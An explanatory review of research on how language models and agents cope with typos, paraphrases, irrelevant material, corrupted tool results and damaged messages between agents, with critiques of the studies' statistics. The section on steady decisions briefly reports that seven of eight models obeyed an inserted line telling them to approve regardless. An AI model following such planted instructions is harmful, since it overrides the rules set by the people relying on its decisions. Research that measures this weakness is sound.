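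*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) provides better evidence that paraphrases can flip answers without changing the question. It tested a model that answers questions about medical images. The original model changed 74% of its answers when the wording changed, even though 78.7% of its answers were correct. Extra training cut the flips to 114 out of 861. Only ten of those came from rewrites that changed the clinical operation in the question or reversed its meaning.

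### Typing errors and speech errors

Light typing errors lower average accuracy only slightly. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, tested six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on 3,360 French questions, each in clean, lightly damaged and more heavily damaged versions. The damage was missing apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), missing accents ("ecole" for "école") or slips to a neighbouring key on a French keyboard. In the heavier versions, the errors affected about 10% of words, or about 5% for missing apostrophes. Accuracy fell by 0.63 to 1.79 percentage points.

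Keyboard slips did the most harm, more than missing accents, even though both affected the same share of words. Two design choices probably kept the losses small. The team left every number intact, so the results don't show what happens when a slip turns 15 into 155. Every question also came with a list of possible answers, which limits the errors a model can make.

Damage can also lower the probability a model gives the right answer without changing which answer it picks. Qwen3-32B lost only 0.68 points of accuracy on the heavier versions, which was not statistically significant. But its negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gives the right answer less probability, rose significantly, from 0.506 to 0.529.

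More typos change more answers, especially in very small models. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) applied a 20% typo rate to a task in which models judge how two sentences relate. A model with 0.8 billion parameters changed 17% of its answers, and a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family changed 8.3%. Models of the same size also differed, with two 9-billion-parameter models changing 8.3% and 5.0% of their answers.

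The effect of typos also depends on the task. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on matching words, the same typo rate flipped 27% of answers and cut accuracy by 13.3 points. Yet in a different answer format, the typos slightly improved the match between the model's confidence and its accuracy, probably because misspelled words no longer matched exactly, which disrupted the misleading word-matching shortcut.

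Models lose more accuracy on transcribed speech than on mistyped text. Ordinary transcription keeps a speaker's hesitations and false starts, while AI dictation tools often reorganise what the speaker said. The sentence structure of speech lowers accuracy more than the "ums" do. With both speech and typos, the loss depends mainly on how many of the question's original tokens remain, and adding extra tokens beside them lowers accuracy only slightly.

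Speech and typing affect a model's results differently when it has to construct or deduce an answer, but not on multiple-choice questions. A model that can think for longer recovers almost everything it lost to keyboard errors, but not what it lost to speech, and extra thinking makes its results on compressed speech worse. This may be because a model can usually work out a misspelled word from the words around it, but has less information when the structure that connects the words has changed.

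These are averages, and much smaller changes can change the answer to a particular question. *perturber* reports a case in which a doubled space made a model switch from a correct exam answer to a wrong one, though the words and answer options were unchanged.

### Medical advice

Clinically irrelevant changes to a patient's message, such as typos, extra whitespace and changes of tone, can change the treatment a model recommends. In *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025), such changes made models' recommendations inconsistent and less accurate, and the errors tended to reduce the care patients would receive. The effects also differed by the patient's gender, even when the model could only infer it. The study tested models available by June 2025, so it is weak evidence about the error rates of current ones.

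*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of four language models with those of 36 medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians. The models were GPT-4, Llama 3 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. Students and models judged from the same cases whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed resources such as a test or a referral. The dataset contains 800 versions of the cases, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

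Format changes changed the students' answers more than the models'. The researchers had one AI play the doctor and another the patient, using the facts in the original case, and then had GPT-4 summarise the patient's side of the conversation. Students who read the conversation or the summary recommended more care at home and fewer resources than students who read the original. The students also agreed with each other less about the summaries, whereas the models agreed more.

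The students may have been right to change their recommendations. The AI patient answered only what the AI doctor asked, so the conversation, and then the summary, could omit a symptom. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that these formats may hide or play down clinical information. Where they do, the change is content corruption, and the models' answers may have stayed steady because the models failed to respond to it.

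The dataset's other main finding is that changes of gender and style moved the models more than the students. For example, a patient might become a man instead of a woman, or say that they "sort of think" something is wrong. But the evidence rests on a measure called mutual information, which is a poor guide here. It describes how much the answer $a$ to the original case tells you about the answer $b$ to the altered one:

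$$\text{MI} = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Gourabathina and colleagues treat higher mutual information as a sign of stability. If a model orders tests for 50 of 100 patients and makes the same choices when the style changes, its mutual information is 0.69. A model that orders tests for 99 of the 100 and also keeps every choice the same is just as stable, but its mutual information is only 0.06 because its answers hardly vary.

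The real models were much like this one, almost never recommending care at home and almost always recommending resources. Their low scores could therefore reflect one-sided answers rather than unstable ones, and only their flip rates could distinguish the two.

### Decisions that hold steady

Emotional stories had almost no effect on models that were applying clear rules. Chun and Elkins, whose mortgage case denies a loan to anyone with a credit score below 680, tested eight models on nine such cases in healthcare, finance and education. They measured the shift in approval rates with Cohen's h, which compares two proportions:

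$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

The result was 0.003, a shift of about 0.15 percentage points from an approval rate of 50%. Chun and Elkins contrast it with values of 0.3 to 0.8 from research on people, which would be shifts of about 15 to 36 points. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from experiments with different tasks. The measure also describes only the net shift, so it can miss decisions that flip in opposite directions.

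The effect was still negligible when Chun and Elkins removed the instructions that told the models to ignore the stories. They also placed the story among the facts of the case and dropped the rule that made it inadmissible. The shift was then 2.3 points, with a margin of error that included zero. In an extension to five immigration cases, stories produced a detectable shift of 0.8 points, within the 3-point range that Chun and Elkins had decided in advance to treat as negligible.

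A model that ignores a sad story may still follow stray text that looks like an instruction. Seven of the eight models obeyed an inserted line telling them to approve regardless.

Newer models can also be very steady when they make risky choices. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a 50% chance of winning 20 units of a made-up currency and a smaller amount for certain. They varied the certain amount to find where a model switched away from the gamble. A model that maximises its average winnings should switch at about 10 units.

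They then changed the prompt in 37 ways that kept its information the same, and in 31 ways that added a sentence that shouldn't matter, such as a note that a financial adviser would review the answer. They also varied the order of the options, the answer format and whether the model saw all the amounts together. None of these changes moved the switching point by more than 0.2 units for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. For Claude Opus 5, the movement ranged from 0.4 to 1.5 units. The paper calls Opus 5 "substantially more stable" than the others, but by the paper's own figures it was the least stable of the four.

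The figures for rewordings and added sentences leave out the most variable fifth of the results, so a few prompts may have had larger effects than these figures show. Among fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, the newer and larger ones were generally steadier, which is another reason not to apply the GPT-4 results in medicine to current models.

Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are steadier because they increasingly calculate the average payoff, which doesn't depend on the question's wording. But models were also steady in three scenarios where they didn't maximise the average payoff. In these scenarios, a bad outcome crossed a stated threshold and had a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing or the authorities seizing a bank. Models avoided the risk, and changes to the prompt moved the switching point by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale.

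In three other scenarios, the bad outcome was only a smaller amount of something, such as revenue or trips, and the prompt left open whether to maximise that amount or be careful. The shifts in these scenarios were 0.15 to 0.24. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that distortions change a model's answers more when it has to weigh competing rules than when it can commit to one.

They call this a tentative theory, and six scenarios can't support much more. Also, in some scenarios, including one about agricultural policy, most of the change in answers came from adding the nudge "your goal is to maximize X". This nudge specifies which rule to follow, so a model that changed its decision may have just been following instructions. A fairer test would use only nudges that leave the choice of rule to the model.

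It is not always good for a model's answers to stay the same, either. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same switching point whether the winnings went to itself, another AI or a person. Opus 5 was more cautious when the winnings went to a person, switching 1.1 units earlier than it did for itself. If people generally dislike risk, Opus 5 is responding to a relevant difference that does not affect GPT-5.6 Sol's answers.

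### Why some answers flip and others do not

A model gives each possible answer a score and, if it isn't choosing at random, picks the highest. The margin is the gap between the top two scores. Suppose the purchasing agent scores "approve" at 2.0 and "refuse" at 1.7. A typo that lowers "approve" by 0.2 and raises "refuse" by 0.2 flips the decision, since "refuse" then leads 1.9 to 1.8. If the margin had been wider, with "refuse" at 0.5, the same typo would not have changed the decision.

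*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves a general version of this for image classifiers, using an argument that applies to any system that picks the highest score. If $\gamma$ is the margin on the clean input, $\Delta_{\text{top}}$ the change in the leading answer's score and $\Delta_j$ the change in the score of a rival $j$, then a flip implies

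$$\gamma \le |\Delta_{\text{top}}| + \max_j |\Delta_j|$$

A distortion changes the model's answer only if it closes the whole gap between the leading answer and a rival, by lowering the leader's score, raising the rival's, or both. A near-tie can survive if both scores move together, and a large enough distortion can overturn a wide margin, as changing "ship 15 units" to "ship 50 units" should.

Confidence sets a minimum for the margin. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, show that if the leading option has probability $p$, the margin is at least

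$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the top answer has probability $p$, the runner-up has at most $1-p$. The difference between their scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the margin is at least 4.6 at 99% confidence but can be as little as 0.4 at 60%.

Zou and colleagues added random noise to the internal state of GPT-2, a very small model by current standards (124 million parameters). When the model wrote its reasoning in words, its accuracy held until the noise reached a threshold and then fell sharply. When it reasoned without words, even small amounts of noise lowered its accuracy. They explain that choosing a word discards any disturbance too small to change the choice, so the disturbance doesn't carry over to the next step.

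That protection is weaker against a distorted message, because the message stays in the model's input. The model processes the same typo again at every step, so a disturbance too small to change one word may still change a later one where the margin is narrower.

The French study by Yu and colleagues is the most direct test on distorted text. In all six models, the answers that went from right to wrong were concentrated in the quarter of questions with the smallest margins. In one example, Qwen3-14B had to divide 30,000 by 10 and then by 10 again. With a few accents missing, it still chose 300, but the probability it gave that answer had changed. With one more missing, it chose a different answer.

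Paraphrasing also tends to change the answers a model is less certain about. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* measured the medical-image model's uncertainty by how evenly it spread its probability over the possible answers. In about 82% of pairs of one question whose answer flipped and one whose answer didn't, the model was less certain about the question whose answer flipped. Leaving out paraphrases that changed a question's meaning made almost no difference. *ProSA* (2024) had already found that language models were less sensitive to the wording of a prompt when they were more confident.

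In Zhang, Koyejo and Yang's experiment with blocks of made-up words, however, a model's answers were only somewhat more likely to change on questions it was already unsure about. All these results are also correlations. Hard questions may have small margins, but a typo may also shift the scores further on those questions. Separating the two effects would require measuring both the margin and the shift on every question.

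Near-ties can also arise partway through a reasoning trace. In *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tracked next-word probabilities as models of up to 8 billion parameters worked through undistorted questions. At each step, they combined the model's uncertainty with the change in its probabilities since the previous step, and they used the highest value in each trace to predict wrong answers. This worked moderately well on arithmetic problems, scoring 0.66 to 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. On one model, the change in probabilities alone scored about 0.52, so most of the predictive power came from uncertainty.

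They suggest that some of these peaks are near-ties, which they call "decision fragility", but they did not test this interpretation with damaged messages. In 100 traces from a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 46% when the peak came in the first quarter of the trace and 14% when it came in the second half, possibly because an early peak leaves the model time to recover.

On a test of logical reasoning, the pattern reversed and the less stable traces were more often correct. Most of the errors came from stable models. A wide margin makes an answer harder to change, whether or not it is correct.

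Margins might also explain why explicit rules make decisions so steady. A model that applies a clear rule may score one answer far above the others, while competing considerations may leave two answers with nearly equal scores. This is a guess, because the direct tests of margins used multiple-choice questions and medical images, not decisions like the mortgage case. If it is right, steadiness depends on how close the answers' scores are, not on how close the case is to the rule's cutoff. A model could then decide steadily on a credit score of 672 when the cutoff is 680, because the rule still gives a clear answer.

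## How do tool-using agents cope with noisy requests and results?

A damaged message can do more harm to an agent than to a model answering a single question, because each step an agent takes uses what earlier steps produced. A wrong value from one tool can affect every later decision, and some of those decisions, such as making a payment or sending an email, are hard to undo.

In two benchmarks from 2026, noisy requests, instructions and tool results lowered agents' scores by roughly a fifth to a quarter on average. The loss depends heavily on the task and on how the researchers made the noise.

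### How one wrong result spreads

Wang and colleagues give the example of an airline passenger who asks how many suitcases a reservation allows. The correct lookup shows an economy ticket with one bag, but a corrupted version shows a first-class ticket with three. If the passenger has four suitcases and asks the agent to pay for any extra ones, the error could spread in three steps.

1. The agent looks up the reservation and reads that it includes three bags.
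2. It subtracts three from four and charges the passenger for one extra bag. The correct charge was for three.
3. It sends the passenger a confirmation that the payment covers all four suitcases.

The agent's arithmetic is right, and each step follows sensibly from the one before. The best time to catch the error is before the charge, for instance if the passenger has mentioned an economy ticket. After step 3, the agent's own confirmation seems to support the lookup, but that confirmation isn't independent evidence.

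The timing of noise also matters. Wang and colleagues added noise early, midway or late in a task, and most models' performance dropped furthest when it came midway. They suggest, but did not test, that an agent is cautious at the start, acts decisively midway on what it has gathered, and has few choices left at the end.

### Noise in requests and in tool results

The benchmark AgentNoiseBench separates noise in user messages from noise in tool results. User noise takes five forms: ambiguous requests, inconsistent requests, redundant detail, changes of topic, and questions that test the limits of what the agent can do.

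A language model writes the noise. Wang and colleagues adjusted its instructions until the noise did as much damage as possible to one strong agent, for which they name OpenAI's o3, while leaving the task solvable:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}\big(A_{\text{ref}}, \mathcal{G}(x;\theta)\big) \quad \text{subject to } \mathcal{G}(x;\theta) \text{ being solvable}$$

Here $x$ is the clean message, $\mathcal{G}$ is the model that writes the noise, $\theta$ is its instructions, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}$ is the drop in performance of the strong agent, $A_{\text{ref}}$. They then used the same instructions for every model they tested, which makes the comparison between models fairer. The kinds of noise come from logs of real use, but their severity comes from a search for whatever does the most harm, so the noise is harsher than an agent would usually meet.

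Noise cut accuracy by an average of 20.8% in tests of 24 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, with four runs per task. The tasks came from τ²-Bench (customer service), VitaBench (services such as food delivery) and two sets of search questions that require several documents.

Wang and colleagues conclude that tool noise does much more harm than user noise. The difference is clear in customer service, where scores average 0.64 on clean tasks, 0.56 with user noise and 0.42 with tool noise. But on VitaBench the two kinds of noise do almost equal harm, lowering scores from 0.41 to 0.33 and 0.32.

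They suggest that a model can often use general knowledge to repair a clumsy request, but can't work out what a reservation contains when the lookup fails. This is plausible, but the noise in user requests may also be milder than the noise in tool results. In their example of an inconsistent request, the passenger thinks the allowance is "either one or three suitcases" and asks the agent to confirm which. In another example, the passenger asks whether one extra suitcase would be acceptable. A competent agent should be able to answer ordinary questions like these.

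The most harmful kind of noise varies with the task. Overall, outright tool failures did more damage than any other tool noise. But in VitaBench's in-store tasks, failures lowered GPT-4.1's score from 59 to 41, while incomplete results lowered it to 13. Contradictory requests were the most harmful user noise overall, but in retail tasks ambiguous requests lowered every model's score more.

Some of these detailed figures look like copying errors. GPT-3.5 and two DeepSeek models have identical results on one of the search datasets, including a clean score of 0.44. GPT-3.5 scored 0.18 on the other dataset, so its average should be 0.31, but the paper's main table gives 0.17.

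### Do thinking models cope worse?

Wang and colleagues report that "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they act, were less robust than non-thinking models in most scenarios. Their main table doesn't support this. Comparing the average clean and noisy scores of its 14 non-thinking and 11 thinking set-ups gives these proportional losses:

| | Without thinking | With thinking |
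|---|---|---|
| Customer service, tool noise | 38% | 31% |
| Customer service, user noise | 13% | 10% |
| VitaBench, tool noise | 26% | 20% |
| VitaBench, user noise | 21% | 17% |
| Search, tool noise | 18% | 22% |

The thinking models lost more only on the search questions. The two groups only partly overlap, so the eight models that appear in both allow a fairer comparison. With tool noise in customer service, six of the eight lost proportionally less when thinking was on. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, lost 32% without thinking and 22% with it. The paper bases its claim on a separate breakdown by scenario, so part of the disagreement may come from how it averages.

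Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning traces. They report that thinking models often mistook noise for a meaningful signal and built their reasoning around it. One of their corrupted tool results gives the correct allowance of one bag, then adds a note that passengers on similar routes "can often bring extra baggage without fees". A model could treat that note as relevant and argue that this passenger qualifies too.

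The team does not seem to have read the traces systematically. The paper doesn't say how many they read, how they sorted them or how often they saw the pattern. It attributes the pattern to training data from which developers had removed the noise, but the team did not test this by training a model on noisy data. The pattern may be real, but the paper doesn't show whether it is common or whether thinking models show it more than other models do.

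A separate analysis of 50 runs measured how uncertain the models were at each step. Their uncertainty fell over the course of tasks without noise. User noise raised it at the start, and tool noise kept it high from the middle onward. This doesn't show that the models explained the noise away, since finding a convincing reason for it might be expected to make them more certain.

### Irrelevant material

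*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) also reports that more reasoning can worsen performance, but its benchmark, NoisyBench, adds irrelevant material to the original message without altering it. This is a presentation change, so the results don't show what an agent does when the message itself is wrong.

NoisyBench uses eleven existing datasets, covering reasoning, alignment (such as social bias), questions about documents, and customer-service tasks with tools. Each model is given every problem in four versions: clean, with a random document, with an unrelated chat history, and with a "hard negative", a passage written to resemble the problem without helping to solve it. After removing additions that might help, the team had 2,766 examples of each version.

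Material that looked relevant usually did the most harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score was 77.8 on the clean problems, 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with an unrelated chat and 48.0 with a hard negative, which is 38.3% below the clean score.

The paper's headline figure of "up to 80%" comes from a much weaker model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and depends on how the paper averages the scores. It uses the harmonic mean, which for $n$ scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

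$$\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/x_i}$$

A single score near zero pulls the harmonic mean down. With hard negatives, the model's score on one customer-service dataset fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which caused most of the drop in the harmonic mean from 32.4 to 6.3. The ordinary average of the same eleven scores fell by about 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

The customer-service results also use a stricter scoring rule than the rest. The agent gets credit only if it succeeds on every one of several attempts, whereas on the other datasets one success is enough. If an agent's chance of success on a single attempt drops from 90% to 70%, its chance of succeeding four times in a row drops from 66% to 24%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts stays above 99%. Comparing drops in score across types of task can therefore be misleading.

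The customer service tasks all use the same scoring rule, so their score drops can be compared. On the retail tasks, an unrelated chat lowered the scores of three of the seven models much more than an unrelated document did. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, for example, fell from 74.8 to 70.4 with a document and to 40.0 with a chat. For the other four models, the document lowered scores about as much as the chat did, or more.

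Lee and colleagues then gave reasoning models tools such as a document retriever and a calculator. The tools improved results on clean problems, but with any of the three kinds of irrelevant material, the agents did worse than the same models without tools. The researchers suggest that agents rely too heavily on whatever is in their context, so they carry ideas from irrelevant text into later steps and run unnecessary searches, which bring in more irrelevant text. The comparison can't establish which of these causes was responsible.

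The finding about extra computation has a similar weakness. Accuracy fell as the models wrote longer reasoning, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the models increasingly misread the noise. But models also tend to write more about hard problems, which they are more likely to get wrong anyway. A better test would compare results on the same problem under different limits on reasoning length.

### Damaged instructions and tool descriptions

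In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models and changed more of what an agent reads. They altered one of four things: the user's request, the written procedure for the task, the context carried over from an earlier conversation, or the descriptions of the tools. For each, they removed something the agent needed, added something irrelevant or introduced an error, which gave twelve altered versions of every task.

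The errors were mostly mild. Xu and colleagues used a model to write them and told it to preserve the meaning of every number, date and amount, so the "incorrect" versions mainly contain misspellings, wrong names and configuration mistakes. The study does not test errors that change a quantity, such as 15 units becoming 50.

Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon contains tasks across ordinary software applications, each scored pass or fail.

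| Model | APEX-Agents, clean → altered | Toolathlon, clean → altered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 34.0 → 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 32.0 → 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 32.0 → 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 28.0 → 21.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 32.0 → 23.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 24.0 → 16.4 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 16.0 → 8.3 |
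| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 12.0 → 7.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 16.0 → 7.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 24.0 → 18.7 |

Noise lowered every model's score on both benchmarks. The average proportional loss was 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. Stronger models tended to lose less, but the relationship was weak and not statistically significant. The two DeepSeek models are almost equal on a general capability index, yet on APEX-Agents one lost 4.4% of its score and the other lost 46.6%.

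The differences between individual models are less reliable than the overall decline, because each model ran each version of a task only once. With 25 tasks, one lucky or unlucky run moves a model's clean Toolathlon score by four points, and without reruns we can't tell how often that happens. Kimi K3's small loss on APEX-Agents makes it look like the most robust model there, but its clean score was 28 points below that of the older Kimi K2.6. If something went wrong in its clean runs, the small loss is weak evidence of robustness.

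Some of the loss from carried-over context may come from adding a conversation at all, rather than from damaging it. APEX-Agents has no earlier conversations, so Xu and colleagues had a model invent one for each task and then damage it. All twelve altered versions are compared with the same clean run, which presumably had no invented conversation.

As in AgentNoiseBench, the most harmful change depended on the task. Among the five models with detailed results, changes to the procedure did the most damage on APEX-Agents. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other change.

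The study also suggests that subtle errors in tool descriptions can do more harm than obvious ones. When Xu and colleagues rewrote a tool's description, Hunyuan-3-High's success rate fell by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 5.3 points when they removed a tool. A false description doesn't trigger an error message, so the agent has no warning. But each figure comes from 19 runs, so the comparison is between about four lost successes and one.

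Noise can make an agent less efficient even when it succeeds. Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens on average in its successful runs on altered tasks. The median barely changed, so a few very long runs account for the increase. In one example, an agent given wrong instructions about its tools kept guessing at the format of a request until one worked at the sixth step. With clean instructions, it made the same call at the second step.

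### What the agents did when they failed

Xu and colleagues read the full records of 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on the clean task and failed on the altered one. Twenty-seven of the records contain no remark that a value or conclusion might be wrong, and two contain only a passing doubt. The last contains a clear statement of the problem, but the model then abandoned the task without asking the user or checking the source. No record contains any suspicion that the input had been altered.

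The most common first error, in 13 of the 30 cases, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later work. The other first errors included invented identifiers, faulty code, missing requirements and professional judgements that contradicted the evidence.

One of the study's examples shows how a missing number can become a confident wrong answer. The agent had to calculate how much value a company would gain from an acquisition. Investors valued the buyer at 17.1 times its annual earnings, and it was buying a company with earnings of \$466 million for 4.5 times that amount. If the market values the new earnings as it does the buyer's own, the gain is

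$$(17.1 - 4.5) \times 466 = 5{,}871.6 \text{ million dollars}$$

The altered context left out the figure 17.1, which still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. The request also included an instruction to hold the buyer's valuation constant, a hint that the figure mattered. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings and dismissed the hint as irrelevant. It multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported \$2,097 million, which is the price of the acquisition rather than the gain.

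These 30 cases are good evidence that an agent can fail without noticing damage, but they can't show how often agents notice it. The sample leaves out every run in which the agent spotted a problem and recovered. It also covers only one model, and because each case is a single run, some of the failures might have happened on the clean task too. Only ten of the cases come from APEX-Agents, where the model's average fell by 41 points over 300 altered runs, so most of that loss lies outside the sample.

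### What counts as a failure

The three benchmarks measure slightly different things. Lee and colleagues keep each dataset's usual scoring, so an agent fails when it gets the wrong result despite having all the information it needs. Xu and colleagues also use the usual scoring, but when they remove essential information, they let the agent ask a simulated user for it. An agent that received "ship units by Friday" could succeed by asking for the quantity, so some failures in this benchmark occur because the agent didn't ask.

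Wang and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which an agent succeeds only if it reaches the right result and every step is valid. This catches an agent that gets the right answer by luck, but it could also penalise one that recovers well from a mistake. If an agent told the passenger that three bags were free, then checked again and corrected itself before charging anything, its earlier mistake could still count as a failure.

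These scores don't distinguish an agent that stops and reports an unreliable lookup from one that charges the wrong amount and sends a confirmation. Both fail the task, but the second does more damage, so this may be the most important distinction for someone deploying an agent. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, discussed earlier, found that agents were more honest about outright refusals than about partial data. A noisy tool that causes fewer failures could therefore still be more dangerous if its failures are harder to see.

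### When is a second measurement worth it?

An agent that distrusts a result can check it, but checking takes time and money that it could spend on something else. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) studied this choice in a simulated laboratory. An agent searches 160,000 candidates for the one with the highest value and can make 60 measurements, four at a time. Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 7.3% of the true value. The agent can use each measurement to test a new candidate or re-test an old one, and at the end it picks a winner.

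Re-testing helps most when the leading candidates are close together. Suppose two candidates have true values of 8.0 and 7.7. If the errors follow a normal distribution, then after one reading each, the worse candidate will look better about 36% of the time. Averaging four readings of each cuts that to about 23%, but takes six extra readings.

Karim and Keon tested five models on an artificial set of candidates and two sets based on real proteins. They compared them with simple fixed strategies, including a "guessing rule" that tries small changes to its best candidate and re-tests that candidate a set number of times each round. The results for the artificial set were:

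| | Measurements spent on re-tests | True value of final pick |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 |

The best possible value was 8.76, and all five models did worse than the guessing rule. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because Karim and Keon chose how many re-tests it used after seeing which number worked best.

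Three models re-tested far too much because they ran short of new candidates to try. Caution about noise doesn't seem to be the main reason. When Karim and Keon removed the random error, so that repeating a test gave the agent no new information, these models still spent between half and nearly all of their measurements on re-tests. Giving them a summary of their past readings changed that share by at most five percentage points, but giving them a list of untried candidates reduced it sharply. On one of the protein sets, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates without the list, and their final picks improved greatly with it.

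The right amount of checking also depends on the task. On the artificial set, one re-test per round helped because the best candidates were so close together. The best candidates on the protein sets were further apart, and at the normal level of noise every re-test that Karim and Keon added to the guessing rule made its pick worse, so an instruction to double-check every result would have been bad advice there. Re-testing began to help only when the noise was about four times the normal level on one protein set and eight times on the other.

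Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem on the artificial set. It explored about as well as the guessing rule but often picked a candidate that had one lucky reading. Karim and Keon replayed its runs and used the last four measurements to re-test its leading candidates. This recovered only about a quarter of what the model had lost by choosing the wrong candidate, because by then it had dozens of candidates with a single reading each, too many to check in one round. More reasoning didn't solve this either. The model sometimes wrote more than 16,000 tokens before choosing its next four measurements, yet in 78% of runs its final pick was based on a single reading.

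## What happens when messages between agents are cut short or altered?

An agent working alone can often look up a fact missing from a damaged message, but an agent in a team may have only the message another agent sent. In experiments on teams, the harm depends mostly on whether the receiving agent can get the information another way. Agents also tend not to notice that information is missing when the message still reads well.

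Developers don't often report faults of this kind. Communication problems, including badly formatted messages, failed connections and messages that never arrived, account for 2.6% of the issues in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). That figure covers only issues that somebody noticed, so it probably leaves out many less obvious failures.

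### Faults at three points in the work

Zhou and colleagues inserted faults into the messages between agents working in teams. The 100 tasks came from a shopping site, a site's administration pages, a Reddit-style forum, software repairs and office work. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B or Qwen3.5-9B, none of which is among today's strongest models.

Zhou and colleagues introduced faults into action requests, observations and evidence handoffs. Suppose a team of agents does the purchasing for the shop. A planner sends an action request when it asks a worker to look up the manager's order. The ordering system sends back the record, which is an observation. The worker then passes the record to a verifier in an evidence handoff, and the verifier checks it before another agent places the order. Zhou and colleagues left the first message of each task intact, because without it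 the team might never have started.

Their software changed each message after the sender wrote it and before the receiver read it, so the models and tools stayed the same. They compared damaged runs with clean runs of the same task, model and team layout, and ran every combination three times. In the main experiment, one fault removed an action request. The other five dropped the evidence handoff, delayed it past its deadline, cut part of its content, altered its content, or replaced it with an out-of-date message.

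The main experiment had 18,900 runs, and further tests brought the total to more than 29,000. The fault reached its target in 15,882 of the main runs, and 80.2% of those ended in task failure.

All 15,882 runs contained a fault, so this failure rate doesn't estimate how often such teams fail in ordinary use. Some of the tasks would have failed even without a fault. The rate also averages over three team layouts, whose individual rates ranged from 47% to 97%.

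In 89.4% of the runs, the fault had a recorded effect on the team, such as a dropped constraint or a plan that drifted. About one in ten of those runs still succeeded.

In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues disturbed the agents' underlying network 3,600 times. In 36% of these runs, they recorded no symptom in the messages the agents received. Corrupted network packets never led an agent to accept altered text, presumably because networks check for such damage. Altered messages are therefore more likely to come from the software that assembles and forwards them, or from the agents that write them.

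### Failures without a warning

Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the team carries on after the fault with no immediate rejection or stop, and then fails. They had complete records for 8,335 failures, of which 1,722 (20.7%) were silent. The share depends heavily on the fault:

| What happened to the message | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the content was missing | 76.2% |
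| The content was altered | 26.3% |
| An old message arrived instead | 10.0% |
| The action request never arrived | 2.3% |
| The evidence handoff never arrived | 0% |
| The message missed its deadline | 0% |

Missing content alone produced 69.6% of the silent failures. About a third of the failures in the main experiment lacked complete records, so the overall share could be somewhat higher or lower.

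When an expected message doesn't arrive, software can usually detect the problem because a timer runs out or a step can't start without its input. A message with a missing part triggers neither, since it arrives on time and in the right format. Only an agent that reads the message and knows what it should contain can notice the gap.

In one forum task, the worker's evidence reached the verifier without three of its required fields. The verifier accepted it, and the record contains no sign that any agent detected the problem. The team's final answer matched the expected one, but the run failed because the scoring rules required the answer to rest on the delivered evidence, which was incomplete. Since a run can fail even when its answer is correct, the 76.2% is not a rate of unnoticed wrong answers.

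### Why a gap is hard to see

Suppose the worker's note should read "15 units, Friday, approved by the manager", but the last four words are cut. "15 units, Friday" still looks like a complete order, so the verifier can object only if it knows that the note should mention an approval. If the note instead said "approved by the supplier", the verifier would have a claim to check.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured this difference with notes from medical consultations. They built 495 pairs, each with a clean note and a flawed copy. They removed a fact from 293 of the copies and added or altered one in the other 202. A model judged each note against the transcript of the consultation. They tried eight versions of the judge, varying what it was asked to check, how it answered and how many times they asked it.

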